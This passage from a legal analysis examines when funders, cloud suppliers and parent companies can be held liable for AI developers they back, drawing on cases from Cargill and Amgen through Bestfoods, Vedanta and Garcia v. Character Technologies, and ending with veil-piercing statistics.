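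*Krivo* should be less reassuring to a sponsor that created the lab. The creditors asked the court to reconsider, citing an older case in which a bank was liable for a company that owed it money. The Fifth Circuit panel refused in a short order (1974), distinguishing the older case because the bank had formed the company, then controlled and managed it.

A cloud company that backs an AI developer may resemble both lenders. Like National Distillers, it sells the developer its most expensive input and has reason to watch the developer's accounts. Like Cargill, it may also want the product, and the FTC's staff study found that cloud companies had obtained access to their partners' technology. Unlike Warren, OpenAI and Anthropic have had their own products and customers, and Anthropic has taken money from two competing cloud companies. A small nonprofit that trains one model on one company's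 chips, for that company's use, would look more like Warren.

The farmers were suing over unpaid contracts, so a person injured by a model could not simply cite the verdict. But the jury found agency under an instruction meant for injury cases, which required actual physical control. Cargill objected to the instruction on appeal, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota replied that the stricter wording could only have helped Cargill.

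### Sponsors of clinical trials

Drug companies have long paid universities to do research the companies need, and their lawyers have worked hard to keep the companies and universities legally separate. Two lawsuits over the same clinical trial show how well that separation works.

Amgen owned GDNF, a protein used as an experimental treatment for Parkinson's disease. A pump implanted in the patient's abdomen delivered it to the brain through tubes. In 2003 Amgen sponsored a trial with 34 patients at several sites, including the University of Kentucky and New York University. Half the patients received a placebo at first. The average benefit fell short of Amgen's target. Amgen then gave every patient the drug, and many felt much better. In September 2004 Amgen stopped the programme, after some patients had developed antibodies against the protein and monkeys given it had developed brain lesions.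 The doctors running the Kentucky trial believed the drug was safe and effective.

The Food and Drug Administration was willing to let the patients continue taking the drug but left the decision to Amgen. Seven of the eight outside experts Amgen consulted advised it to stop, and it refused to continue the treatment. The patients then sued to make the company keep supplying the drug, an aim that Pharmaceutical Executive's *People vs. Amgen* noted was unusual.

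In the Sixth Circuit's *Abney v. Amgen* (2006), eight Kentucky patients relied on a consent form that let them choose to continue treatment for up to 24 months. The patients and doctors had signed the form but Amgen had not, so the patients had to show that the doctors could bind Amgen. The court thought they were unlikely to show this. Under Kentucky law, the most important question was who had the right to control the details of the work, and federal rules made the doctors responsible for running the trial and protecting the patients. The doctors were specialists who worked at their university, not at an Amgen site, and Amgen paid the university a set amount. The contract also described the university as an independent contractor that could not bind Amgen.

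A claimant against an AI company would want to know who wrote the trial's protocol, because it fixed what the researchers would do. Judge Boyce Martin wrote in his opinion that the university had agreed to carry out "Amgen's Protocol", but later wrote that the doctors had drafted the protocol themselves. The inconsistency may come from an earlier trial that Kentucky's doctors designed and Amgen took over as sponsor. The University of Kentucky's *Within Subject, Dose-Escalation Trial*, a project record, lists $824,512 from Amgen for a study of the same drug that began in 2002.

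Amgen did have complete control over whether the patients could keep receiving the drug, but this did not help them because they were trying to enforce a promise that only the doctors had made. A person injured by a sponsored AI model would be in a different position if the sponsor had made the decision that led to the injury. The Sixth Circuit also never finally ruled that the doctors were not agents, because it was reviewing only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion in refusing an emergency order.

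Two of the three judges suggested that the patients might have had a better case against the university's review board and the doctors. The third judge declined to join that passage. The suggestion helps sponsors because it directs claims toward the lab instead.

The New York patients lost more completely, because in *Suthers v. Amgen* (2006) Judge Kevin Castel of the Southern District of New York dismissed all six of their claims before hearing any evidence. The patients argued, among other things, that Amgen was their fiduciary, meaning that it had to put their interests first. Castel reasoned that nobody would trust a trial that a drug company ran itself, because the company has a financial interest in the result. Under the federal rules, independent researchers therefore recruit and monitor the patients, overseen by a review board. The sponsor is supposed to keep its distance, which it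 could not do if it were also the patients' fiduciary.

On negligence, Castel applied the rule that a volunteer who starts to help may stop for any reason, as long as the other person is no worse off than before. The patients said their symptoms returned when the drug stopped, but not that they were worse off than before the trial. He did not decide whether the doctors were Amgen's agents. He pointed out that nobody had accused Amgen of designing or making the drug carelessly, or of failing to warn about it. A patient poisoned by the drug could have made those claims against Amgen directly, no matter how independent the university was.

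The courts were confident in this separation because of the rules on human experiments. A university group that trains a model on text from the web will usually have no review board supervising the training, and no regulation requires the sponsor to stay out of it. An AI company could still write "independent contractor" into the agreement, as Amgen did, but that label is not decisive under the definition that the Supreme Court of Minnesota used, so judges would have to find out who made the choices.

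Even in medicine, sponsors may be less separate from the research than the judges assumed. Duke Health reported on a survey of clinical trial contracts in which the median share that guaranteed publication was under 1 per cent. Jeremy Sugarman of Duke University, who co-wrote the survey, said that the agreements often failed to ensure that researchers could see the final data. A sponsor that decides whether the results are published has considerable influence over the research, although neither Amgen case was decided on that point.

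### Paid by one organisation, directed by another

Funders also lend experts, who may do harm while the funder is still paying their salaries. This was the issue in a lawsuit over notorious American medical experiments.

Between 1946 and 1948, researchers from the US Public Health Service deliberately exposed people in Guatemala to syphilis, gonorrhoea and chancroid. The 1,308 subjects included prisoners, soldiers, sex workers and psychiatric patients, and the youngest was ten years old. There is no evidence that they consented. The Public Health Service directed and paid for the work, including through a $110,450 grant to the Pan-American Sanitary Bureau, an international health organisation.

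Victims and their families first sued American officials and the Bureau's successor, but a judge dismissed that case in 2012, largely because of government and international immunity. Another 2015 suit, brought by 842 people, named Johns Hopkins University, the Rockefeller Foundation and the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb. The plaintiffs sued under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain violations of international law. They alleged that the defendants' doctors had helped plan, approve and oversee the experiments. They later dropped Bristol-Myers from the case.

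According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Holds That ATS Claims for Medical Experimentation Are Not Impermissibly Extraterritorial* (2022), the trial judge in *Alvarez v. Johns Hopkins* accepted that the statute could apply although the experiments had taken place abroad. But he granted summary judgment to the university and the foundation, which means he saw nothing for a jury to decide. The families appealed only against the foundation, and only on the claim concerning one man.

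Dr Frederick Soper was an associate director at the Rockefeller Foundation. In February 1947 the foundation assigned him to the Pan-American Sanitary Bureau, which he directed. The Bureau was short of money, so Rockefeller kept paying his salary and benefits until January 1948. The renewed grant for the Guatemala study named him "Investigator", and he kept a journal about the experiments. Rockefeller also had its own interest in a cure for syphilis.

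In the Fourth Circuit's *In re Estate of Alvarez v. Rockefeller Foundation* (2024), all three judges ruled for the foundation. They explained that a worker lent by one employer to another acts for whichever employer has the power to direct that particular work. Who pays the wages is useful evidence of this but does not settle it. Nothing showed that Rockefeller had directed Soper at the Bureau, whose constitution forbade staff to take outside instructions. Soper himself had written that he was no longer with the foundation. The foundation's general interest in curing syphilis was too remote from what he did to make it liable.

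The families also pointed out that Soper had to send Rockefeller monthly reports. The judges refused to consider this because the families had not properly raised it in the lower court. The argument might not have changed the result, since having to report to the foundation did not mean Soper had to obey it, but the reports would have shown what the foundation knew. Judge Harvie Wilkinson wrote separately that there was no evidence that anyone had consulted the foundation about the experiments or told it of their methods.

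The other link to Rockefeller was Thomas Parran, who approved the project as Surgeon General while he was a trustee of the foundation. The trial judge found that he had not been acting for the foundation, and the families did not appeal that finding. Sharing a trustee does not make a funder responsible for what that trustee does in another job.

An AI company that seconds engineers to an outside lab could rely on the same rule. If the lab sets their tasks, it is probably responsible for their mistakes, even if the company pays them. But if they keep taking orders from their old managers about the training data or the release, the company probably is. Their messages from that period would probably be stronger evidence than the secondment agreement. The company would be wise to have the lab's constitution or bylaws forbid outside instructions, as the Bureau's did. The two Guatemala lawsuits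 ended without a judgment for any victim.

### Funders who misrepresent the research

The tobacco companies paid for research through a separate nonprofit, the Council for Tobacco Research, which gave grants to university scientists. Their lawyers could have made many of the arguments that worked for Amgen and Rockefeller, but the companies still lost, because the government sued them over their own conduct.

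Cigarette makers founded the Council's predecessor after studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research into tobacco and health. They funded the organisation for more than four decades. A board of outside scientists reviewed ordinary grant applications, but industry lawyers heavily influenced a separate stream of "special projects", choosing work that might help the companies in court or before Congress.

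The US government sued in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written to fight organised crime that also covers businesses that join together in repeated fraud. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers and addictiveness of smoking. They had used the Council to suggest that the link between smoking and disease was still an open question, and had claimed that its research was independent when the lawyers' projects were not. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

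Kessler held the companies liable for their own statements to the public and for joining together to make them, so she did not need to find that the university scientists were the companies' agents. Many of the scientists were doing honest work, and the government had not sued them. The Council had closed by then, as the industry's 1998 settlement with the states required, but its closure did not protect the companies.

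The remedy was limited. An earlier appeals ruling had stopped the government from claiming the industry's past profits under the statute, so Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements and to stop using terms such as "light" that implied a safer cigarette. No smoker received any money from the judgment. Someone harmed by an AI model would need to bring an ordinary fraud claim and show that they had relied on what the company said.

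The AI equivalent would be a company that presents a lab as independent while its lawyers decide which of the lab's safety studies go ahead. If customers or regulators relied on the studies' results, the company could be liable for deceiving them even if it had no control over the training. Its funding would be lawful, and the case against it would rest on evidence that it had hidden its influence.

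### Europe's test for captive research bodies

The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market contains a test for when a research organisation is too close to a company, and German courts have applied it to LAION, the nonprofit whose dataset Stability AI used. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (using software to find patterns in large amounts of material), and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 gives everyone else a similar permission, but owners can withdraw it by reserving their rights.

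Companies would prefer the version without an opt-out. To stop them from using it through a friendly nonprofit, the directive excludes any organisation over which a company has decisive influence if that company also gets preferential access to the results. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a company that has control as a shareholder or member. Ordinary cooperation is allowed, and a university can use a private partner's technology for its data mining without losing its status.

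The influence condition is less demanding than agency in one respect, since nobody has to show that the company directed the particular copying. But it concerns control over the organisation, which a large donation does not necessarily bring. Preferential access matters for much the same reason as the grain did in Cargill's case, because it is a sign that the research body is working for the company.

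Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION for copying one of his pictures. In 2021 LAION had downloaded the picture from a stock-photo agency's website, whose terms prohibited automated downloading, and used software to check that it matched its description. The LAION-5B dataset contained only the link and description, so Kneschke sued over the copy made for the check.

The Hamburg Regional Court rejected his claim in September 2024. It held that assembling the dataset counted as scientific research because other researchers could use it to obtain findings, even though assembling it produced none by itself. The court considered the purpose noncommercial because LAION gave the dataset away, although companies could also use it and some of LAION's members had paid jobs at AI companies.

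Kneschke replied that Stability AI backed LAION. The court placed the burden of proof on him and held that he had not shown both decisive influence and preferential access, as the German version of the rule requires. Stability AI's support, which included money and computing power, did not meet that requirement. Since anyone could download the finished dataset, preferential access would have been hard to prove even if LAION had depended heavily on Stability AI.

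A photographer would struggle to prove such ties. The nonprofit and its backer hold any agreements between them, and German courts give claimants much less access to an opponent's documents than American courts do. A company could have early access to the data, or a private understanding about what the nonprofit will collect next, without outsiders knowing.

In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal. It upheld LAION's reliance on the research exception and held that the general exception also protected the copying. The law requires a reservation of rights to be recognisable by software, and the court was not satisfied that software in 2021 could have recognised the agency's, which was written in ordinary prose. Because either exception was enough to protect LAION, the ruling on its backers was not essential to the result. The court allowed a further appeal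 to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The rulings concern the making of a dataset and leave open whether a company that later trains a model on it has infringed copyright. If Kneschke had won, his claim would have been against LAION, because a research body that fails the test loses its exception and becomes the infringer unless another exception applies. He would still have needed a separate legal ground to collect from Stability AI, which paid for LAION's computers.

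## When is a backer liable for its own part in building the model?

To collect from Stability AI, Kneschke would have had to connect the company to LAION's conduct. A direct liability claim doesn't require that connection because it concerns the funder's own conduct, and it works just as well when the trainer is a separate company that follows every corporate formality.

The hard part is deciding which of a backer's actions make it liable. Every backer does something for the business it backs, but courts do not hold a bank liable for the products of every company it lends to. Judges developed most of the rules in cases about a chemical plant, breast implants, asbestos and a copper mine. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida applied similar ideas in a case about a chatbot that Google had backed.

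### The parent that runs the plant

*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) concerned a chemical business that had been polluting soil and groundwater near Muskegon, Michigan, for years. In 1965 the food group CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary called Ott to buy the business. The pollution continued, and CPC sold Ott in 1972. The next owner went bankrupt. The federal government faced a clean-up bill of tens of millions of dollars and sued CPC, among others, under CERCLA, a pollution statute that requires whoever owned or operated the site when the waste went into the ground to pay for the clean-up.

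The trial judge held CPC liable, partly because it had chosen Ott's directors and filled its senior posts with CPC people. Justice David Souter, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, thought the judge should have examined CPC's relationship with the plant rather than its relationship with Ott. Those facts showed that CPC controlled Ott, and a claimant who relies on that kind of control has to pierce the veil. To be liable as an operator, CPC itself had to have run the plant, which Souter defined narrowly as managing, directing or carrying out work specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about following environmental rules.

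Several of Ott's officers also held jobs at CPC, as is common in corporate groups. Courts presume that such people act for the subsidiary when they do its business, so the government could not win just by showing that they had made the bad decisions. But Souter gave three examples of how a parent could still be an operator. It could run the plant jointly with the subsidiary, an officer with both jobs could stray so far from normal practice that he was serving the parent, or someone who worked only for the parent could direct what happened at the plant.

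There was evidence of the last of these. G.R.D. Williams, CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs, held no post at Ott but had played a prominent part in its environmental decisions and its dealings with regulators. The Court sent the case back for a closer look at what he had done.

People hurt by an AI model cannot sue under CERCLA, and a training run is not a facility under the statute. The distinction between running a company and running its dangerous activity still applies, because anyone can be negligent in work they do themselves. A funder's executive who joins the lab's board and votes for a risky dataset would normally be treated as acting for the lab. An engineer on the funder's payroll who has no post at the lab but tells it which safety filter to remove is in the same position as Williams in Bestfoods. A funder could exploit the presumption that people with posts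 at the lab act for the lab by giving its engineers titles there, but a claimant could rebut it with messages showing that the engineers followed the funder's orders.

A backer can also be liable for how it controls a developer's budget. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA, Inc.* (2007), the families of two mechanics killed in a refinery fire near Chicago blamed the refinery company's parent for a budget strategy that left too little money for safety and training. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. It held that setting a subsidiary's budget is an ordinary part of ownership, but that a parent may be liable if it specifically directs a budget strategy in disregard of the subsidiary's interests and injury is foreseeable. By that reasoning, an AI funder would not be liable merely for giving a lab $50 million for a training run, but it could be if it told the lab to stay within that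 budget by dropping the safety tests.

### Testing another company's product

A company can also take on a duty by agreeing to help with safety. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, someone who agrees to provide a service, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that it is necessary to protect other people must provide it with reasonable care. Lawyers call failing to do so negligent undertaking. Injured people can sue if the careless work increased the risk, if the helper had taken over a duty that someone else owed them, or if they or the company receiving the help relied on it.

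Two state supreme courts applied this rule to Dow Chemical in 1998 and reached opposite results. Dow Chemical and the glass maker Corning each owned half of Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants. Thousands of women claimed that the implants had made them ill, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Dow Chemical had never made or sold an implant, but its toxicologists had tested silicones for Dow Corning starting in the 1940s. The women argued that this testing was careless.

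In *Artiglio v. Corning Inc.*, the California Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical without a trial. Dow Chemical's toxicologists had studied silicone compounds in general, much of it long before most of the women received their implants, and Dow Corning decided what to make from the compounds. The court thought the research was too remote from implants for Dow Chemical to have recognised it as a service necessary to protect these patients. If the court had ruled the other way, a laboratory that once found a raw material fairly harmless could have owed a duty to the users of every product later made from it.

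In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Mahlum*, the Nevada Supreme Court upheld an award of about $4.1 million against Dow Chemical to Charlotte Mahlum and her husband. Her implants had come from Dow Corning. The majority thought the jury was entitled to find that Dow Corning had relied on Dow Chemical for safety research and that Dow Chemical had not followed up signs that silicones affect the body. The court threw out $10 million in punitive damages. It also rejected the claims that Dow Chemical had concealed the danger, acted in concert with Dow Corning or aided and abetted it, which left carelessness in the testing as the only ground for liability.

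Part of the difference is procedural, because an appeal court defers much more to a jury's findings than to a claimant's arguments before trial. The judges also described the undertaking differently. Dow Chemical probably owed implant patients a duty if it had agreed to be Dow Corning's safety laboratory, but not if it had agreed only to study some chemicals. California's narrower description looks more convincing, especially for work done decades earlier. Mahlum's case has another weakness, since in 1999 an Institute of Medicine committee found no good evidence that silicone implants cause disease throughout the body.

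Even on the Californian view, a funder that tests a lab's finished chatbot shortly before release will find it much harder to argue that its work was remote. The funder knows the product, its likely users and the purpose of the test, and the lab may skip its own tests because the funder has done them. A cloud company that publishes a general method for testing models would be closer to Dow Chemical's position in *Artiglio*.

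The rule gives funders a reason to avoid testing, since a funder that tests nothing has undertaken nothing. That incentive is limited because the duty covers only what the funder took on, and a funder that tests carefully has not breached it. A funder that refuses to test may still be liable on other grounds if it knows about a danger and keeps helping to build the model.

### The parent's duty of care in England

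English courts have held parent companies liable by a similar route. David Chandler worked for a subsidiary of Cape, an asbestos group, in Uxbridge around 1960, and learned in 2007 that he had asbestosis. By then the subsidiary no longer existed, and it had no insurance that covered his illness, so he sued the parent. He won in the Court of Appeal in *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012). The same group had earlier escaped American judgments in *Adams v Cape* because the court refused to pierce the corporate veil. Lady Justice Arden emphatically rejected any suggestion that Chandler's case involved veil piercing.

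Cape employed a group medical adviser, knew that asbestos dust was escaping from the factory and had more expertise than its subsidiary. Arden set out when a parent in that position may owe its subsidiary's workers a duty of care. The two businesses must be the same in a relevant respect, and the parent must have, or ought to have, superior knowledge of health and safety in the industry. The parent must also know, or ought to know, that the subsidiary's work practices are unsafe and that the subsidiary or its workers would rely on the parent to use that knowledge to protect the workers.

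The UK Supreme Court loosened this list in *Vedanta Resources plc v Lungowe* (2019), where Lord Briggs said that Arden's four points were only examples. About 1,800 Zambian villagers had sued the London company Vedanta and its subsidiary Konkola Copper Mines in England, saying that waste from Konkola's copper mine had poisoned their water and land. Lord Briggs reasoned that owning a company allows the parent to intervene in it but doesn't oblige it to. Whether the parent owes a duty of care depends on how far it actually took over, supervised or advised on the activity that did the harm.

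Briggs mentioned several ways a parent company could come to owe a duty of care. It may write a group-wide policy that contains a dangerous mistake, or take active steps to see that its subsidiaries follow a policy. It may even owe a duty because it told the public that it supervised its subsidiaries, whether or not it did. Vedanta had published a report describing its control over environmental standards across the group. The court held that the villagers had an arguable case, which was all they needed at that stage, and the parties settled in 2021 before trial.

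The last of Briggs's points should worry AI companies, because they publish a great deal about safety. If a company announces that it reviews every model its affiliates train, and then reviews none, an English claimant could cite the announcement against it. Briggs also said that parent company liability was not a special category of negligence. So in principle, a funder with no shares in a lab could owe the same duty if it supervised the lab's safety work, although it would have fewer opportunities to supervise.

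### Google and Character.AI

The first American ruling on the backer of an AI developer was *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, in April 2023. According to her complaint, he became dependent on it, withdrew from his family and his basketball team, and believed that a character from *Game of Thrones* was real. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after messaging that character. Garcia sued the company that ran the app, its two founders and Google.

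The complaint traced the app back to Google, where Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked on LaMDA, a language model trained for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google researchers had warned that people might attach too much meaning to text from such a model. Google still encouraged the two men to stay and keep developing the technology. They began working on a start-up before they left Google in November 2021, and launched Character.AI nearly a year later.

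In May 2023 Character.AI partnered with Google's cloud business, which supplied the specialised chips that its model ran on. Google received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's model. Google rehired the founders, along with several key employees, and gave up its note.

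Garcia argued that Google had helped to create the product. She did not have to overcome limited liability, because Google was never an ordinary shareholder. She dropped Alphabet, Google's parent, at a hearing in April 2025.

Judge Anne Conway's order of 21 May 2025 let almost all of the claims continue but made no findings of fact. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case before anyone gathered evidence, and at that stage a judge must assume that the facts in the complaint are true and decide only whether they could support a claim. The most important allegation, that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, was made on "information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they have reason to suspect but cannot yet prove.

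Google's spokesman José Castañeda denied this, saying that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*, 2025).

### The founders and the alter ego theory

Shazeer and De Freitas objected that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds were missing and relied on an exception that lets the court treat a company's presence in Florida as its shareholders' own if the company is their alter ego. To use it, she had to allege the elements of veil piercing, which in Florida are total domination of the company, a fraudulent or improper use of it, and an injury caused by that use.

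Garcia's complaint never used the words "alter ego", but it alleged that the founders had personally coded much of the model and directed the company's staff. It also alleged that they had set up the company to get round Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and had then gone back to Google, leaving behind "a shell of a company". Conway thought these allegations could conceivably support an alter ego theory. The founders had not contested the point in their sworn statements because, they said, they had not known that Garcia was making it.

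Conway denied the founders' motions without prejudice and told them to wait 90 days before trying again, so that Garcia could gather evidence. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, later described the founders as subject to the court's jurisdiction, but Conway had not decided that question.

Sewell died about five months before Google announced the deal that brought the founders back, so the departure that supposedly hollowed out the company could not have caused his death. At most, it could have made it harder for his family to collect damages. The allegation about avoiding Google's safety rules fits the dates better, but start-ups often begin by releasing something a founder's former employer would not release, and doing so is not obviously improper.

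Both founders renewed their motions in August 2025 and denied being alter egos of the company, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders argue they don't belong in Florida lawsuit over teen's suicide* (2025). Garcia replied that Shazeer had essentially controlled the company. Law360's running list of its coverage, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, includes no ruling on the renewed motions before the settlement.

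### Google as the maker of a part

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia answered that Google had made a component of it. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it helped substantially to integrate the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

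Google had made some of LaMDA's technology publicly available. Conway reasoned that if Character.AI had merely used similar technology, Google had not supplied a component, just as a drug company does not supply the label when a generic drug maker copies its wording. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design, and that its engineers had built the original model.

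On integration, Judge Conway relied on the cloud partnership. Garcia alleged that without Google's chips the chatbot "wouldn't be a product". Conway considered Google's involvement greater than that of a car-seat manufacturer in an earlier Florida case, which was not liable merely because it had designed its seats with the car company. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's human manner, which led Sewell to believe its words came from someone accountable for them.

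A company that supplies only computing power has least reason to fear this part of the order. Nobody alleged that the chips were defective. They counted as evidence that Google had helped build its own model into the app, so the claim depended on Google having supplied the model too. A company that rents out chips and contributes no other technology would be in a position much closer to Shell's if Shell had only sold resin.

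The chip argument is also incomplete, because if Google's partnership began in May 2023, the chatbot had already been running for months without it. Garcia might have answered this with evidence that Google was supplying the company earlier, or that the product could not have grown without Google.

Component liability also requires a product. Conway held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the missing age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for complaints about the ideas in the characters' conversations. She was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, a defence that would have defeated every claim. Again, this was a ruling for that stage of the case.

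The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the component ruling could damage the whole industry. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he read it as suggesting that anyone who lets other companies build on a language model might be strictly liable for what those companies build. Model makers would then keep their models to themselves, making the market even more concentrated. He also doubts that a court can separate an app's design from its expression.

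The rule is somewhat narrower than Goldman fears. A supplier is not liable for a sound component that another company misuses, unless the supplier took a substantial part in putting the product together. But much depends on what makes a general-purpose model defective. Goldman's fear is more justified on this point, because if sounding human is a defect, nearly every chatbot has it and the limit would protect few suppliers.

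### Google as an aider and abettor

The other theory, aiding and abetting, would apply to a backer that supplied no technology. Someone aids and abets a wrong if they actually know about it and substantially assist it. Carelessness is not enough, and neither is providing a routine business service to a customer who turns out to be a wrongdoer. Banks usually win these cases, because seeing suspicious transactions does not prove that the bank knew of a fraud.

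Conway found it plausible that Google had actual knowledge because its employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, which Google had declined to release and on which Character.AI was allegedly based. She compared this with an earlier case in which a Wells Fargo investigator had examined a fraudster's accounts and written up the findings. Google objected that product liability requires no knowledge, so nobody could knowingly assist it. Conway answered that a company can still know that another is distributing a defective product.

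To decide whether the assistance was substantial, the judge used factors from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). In that case, a burglar killed a doctor who surprised him, and a federal appeals court held the burglar's partner liable because she had done the paperwork for his business in stolen goods for years and knew that something criminal was going on. The factors include how much help the defendant gave, for how long, and how close the two parties were. Garcia alleged that Google's chips were necessary to the product and that the relationship was close and lasting.

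Google's best authority was *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court case. After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism statute. The group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and the companies allegedly knew it. The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It held that someone who aids a wrong must consciously and culpably take part in it so as to help it succeed, and that the platforms had only let the group use services that were open to everyone. Under a looser rule, phone companies and email providers could be liable for their customers' crimes.

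Conway thought Google's cloud service differed from Twitter's platform because it was available only to highly sophisticated customers. Google had also tailored the service to Character.AI's needs, whereas Twitter had not customised anything for the Islamic State.

The distinction is reasonable but does not settle the matter. Cloud companies adapt their service for most large customers, and doing so shows a closer relationship but not a wish to see the customer do harm. *Taamneh* required culpable participation, and Conway discussed mainly the nature of the service. But *Taamneh* interpreted a federal statute, while Florida's courts decide what Florida's common law requires. Google's link to the harm was also much more direct, because its chips allegedly ran the model that sent the messages, while the platforms in *Taamneh* had no connection with the particular attack.

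Knowledge may have been the weaker point. Google's knowledge in 2021 concerned LaMDA, and Character.AI released a different product after its founders had left Google. Goldman pointed out that Google might have believed that one of the companies had dealt with the problem, and that a judge could not consider evidence of this until later. A funder that has tested the lab's actual model and recorded its flaws would be at much greater risk of liability, because its report would help prove knowledge even if the testing was careful.

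Garcia also claimed that Google had been unjustly enriched by her son's data. Conway rejected the claim to the extent that it rested on Google's access to models trained on users' conversations, because that benefit was indirect. She let it continue on the allegation that Google had received the users' data itself. On negligence, she held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public", but she did not explain how that applied to Google, which said that it had released nothing.

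### Settlement and bankruptcy

A defendant in federal court usually cannot immediately appeal an order like Conway's, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by FIRE, a free-speech organisation that opposed the ruling. No appeal court had reviewed the order when a filing on 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement with all the remaining defendants, including Google and both founders. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

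*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the settlement terms are secret and that the filings contain no admission of liability. Outsiders don't know whether Google paid anything. Companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones, and Google had reason to avoid a trial about a child's death whatever its chances of winning. Settling also let it avoid handing over more internal documents about LaMDA.

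The case shows more clearly why families sue the backer. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney would get a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property, CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported. Two years earlier, Google had agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that brought it the founders and a non-exclusive licence.

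If the sale raised only Disney's $20 million, creditors as a group would receive less than 40 cents per dollar owed, before bankruptcy costs. A family with a new claim would be one of those creditors. The company blamed legal and regulatory pressure and operational problems, and Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, notes that Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI. Where the $2.7 billion went would now matter to an alter ego claim. If most of it reached shareholders while lawsuits were foreseeable, the complaint's phrase about a shell would seem more plausible than it did in 2025.

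### Claims against Microsoft

Microsoft was the next backer to face such claims. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed two claims against it but allowed a third to go to trial, Elon Musk's claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted OpenAI's breach of its charitable trust, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Her ruling went further than Conway's because she had evidence before her, not just a complaint. However, the claim concerned money given to a charity, not harm from a model. It failed in May with the rest of Musk's case because he had sued too late.

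The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified the son's paranoid delusions (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). They accuse Microsoft of approving the release of a version of ChatGPT although it knew that OpenAI had cut the safety testing short. This allegation is more precise than any Garcia made against Google, because it concerns a particular decision about the product that allegedly did the harm. If the heirs can prove it, Microsoft could not defend itself by saying it was only an investor and a cloud supplier.

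A related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, concerns the son's own death. Daily Journal (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to pause it while the state case went ahead. He ruled on which court should proceed and did not decide whether anyone behind the developer was liable.

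## How well does a separate entity protect its backer in practice?

The lawsuits over Character.AI and ChatGPT show how an injured family can try to reach a backer, but not how often this works. Legal scholars have counted veil-piercing decisions for decades, and economists have studied whether companies take more risks when a separate entity will bear the losses. Their evidence comes from family businesses, factories and oil wells, not AI.

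### How often courts pierce the veil

Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) was the first large count of veil-piercing cases. His team searched Westlaw for cases decided up to 1985 and recorded who owned each company, the type of claim and the judge's reasons. Courts pierced the veil in 636 of 1,583 cases, and the rate barely changed from decade to decade.

Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) extended the count to 2006. His search returned 15,188 cases, and 2,908 remained after he removed those that concerned other doctrines, such as direct liability, or ended before trial.

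| Share of cases in which courts pierced | Thompson | Oh |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 40.18% | 48.51% |
| Owner is an individual | 43.13% | 51.69% |
| Owner is a company | 37.21% | 41.17% |
| Contract claims | 41.98% | 46.24% |
| Tort claims (mostly injuries and damage) | 30.97% | 47.75% |

Both studies found that courts pierce the veil less often to reach corporate parents than to reach individual owners. Many scholars had expected the reverse, because piercing a subsidiary's veil leaves the parent's own shareholders protected. In Oh's data, the gap was widest in negligence cases, which matter most for AI. Courts in those cases reached individual owners 51.88 per cent of the time and corporate parents 31.33 per cent.

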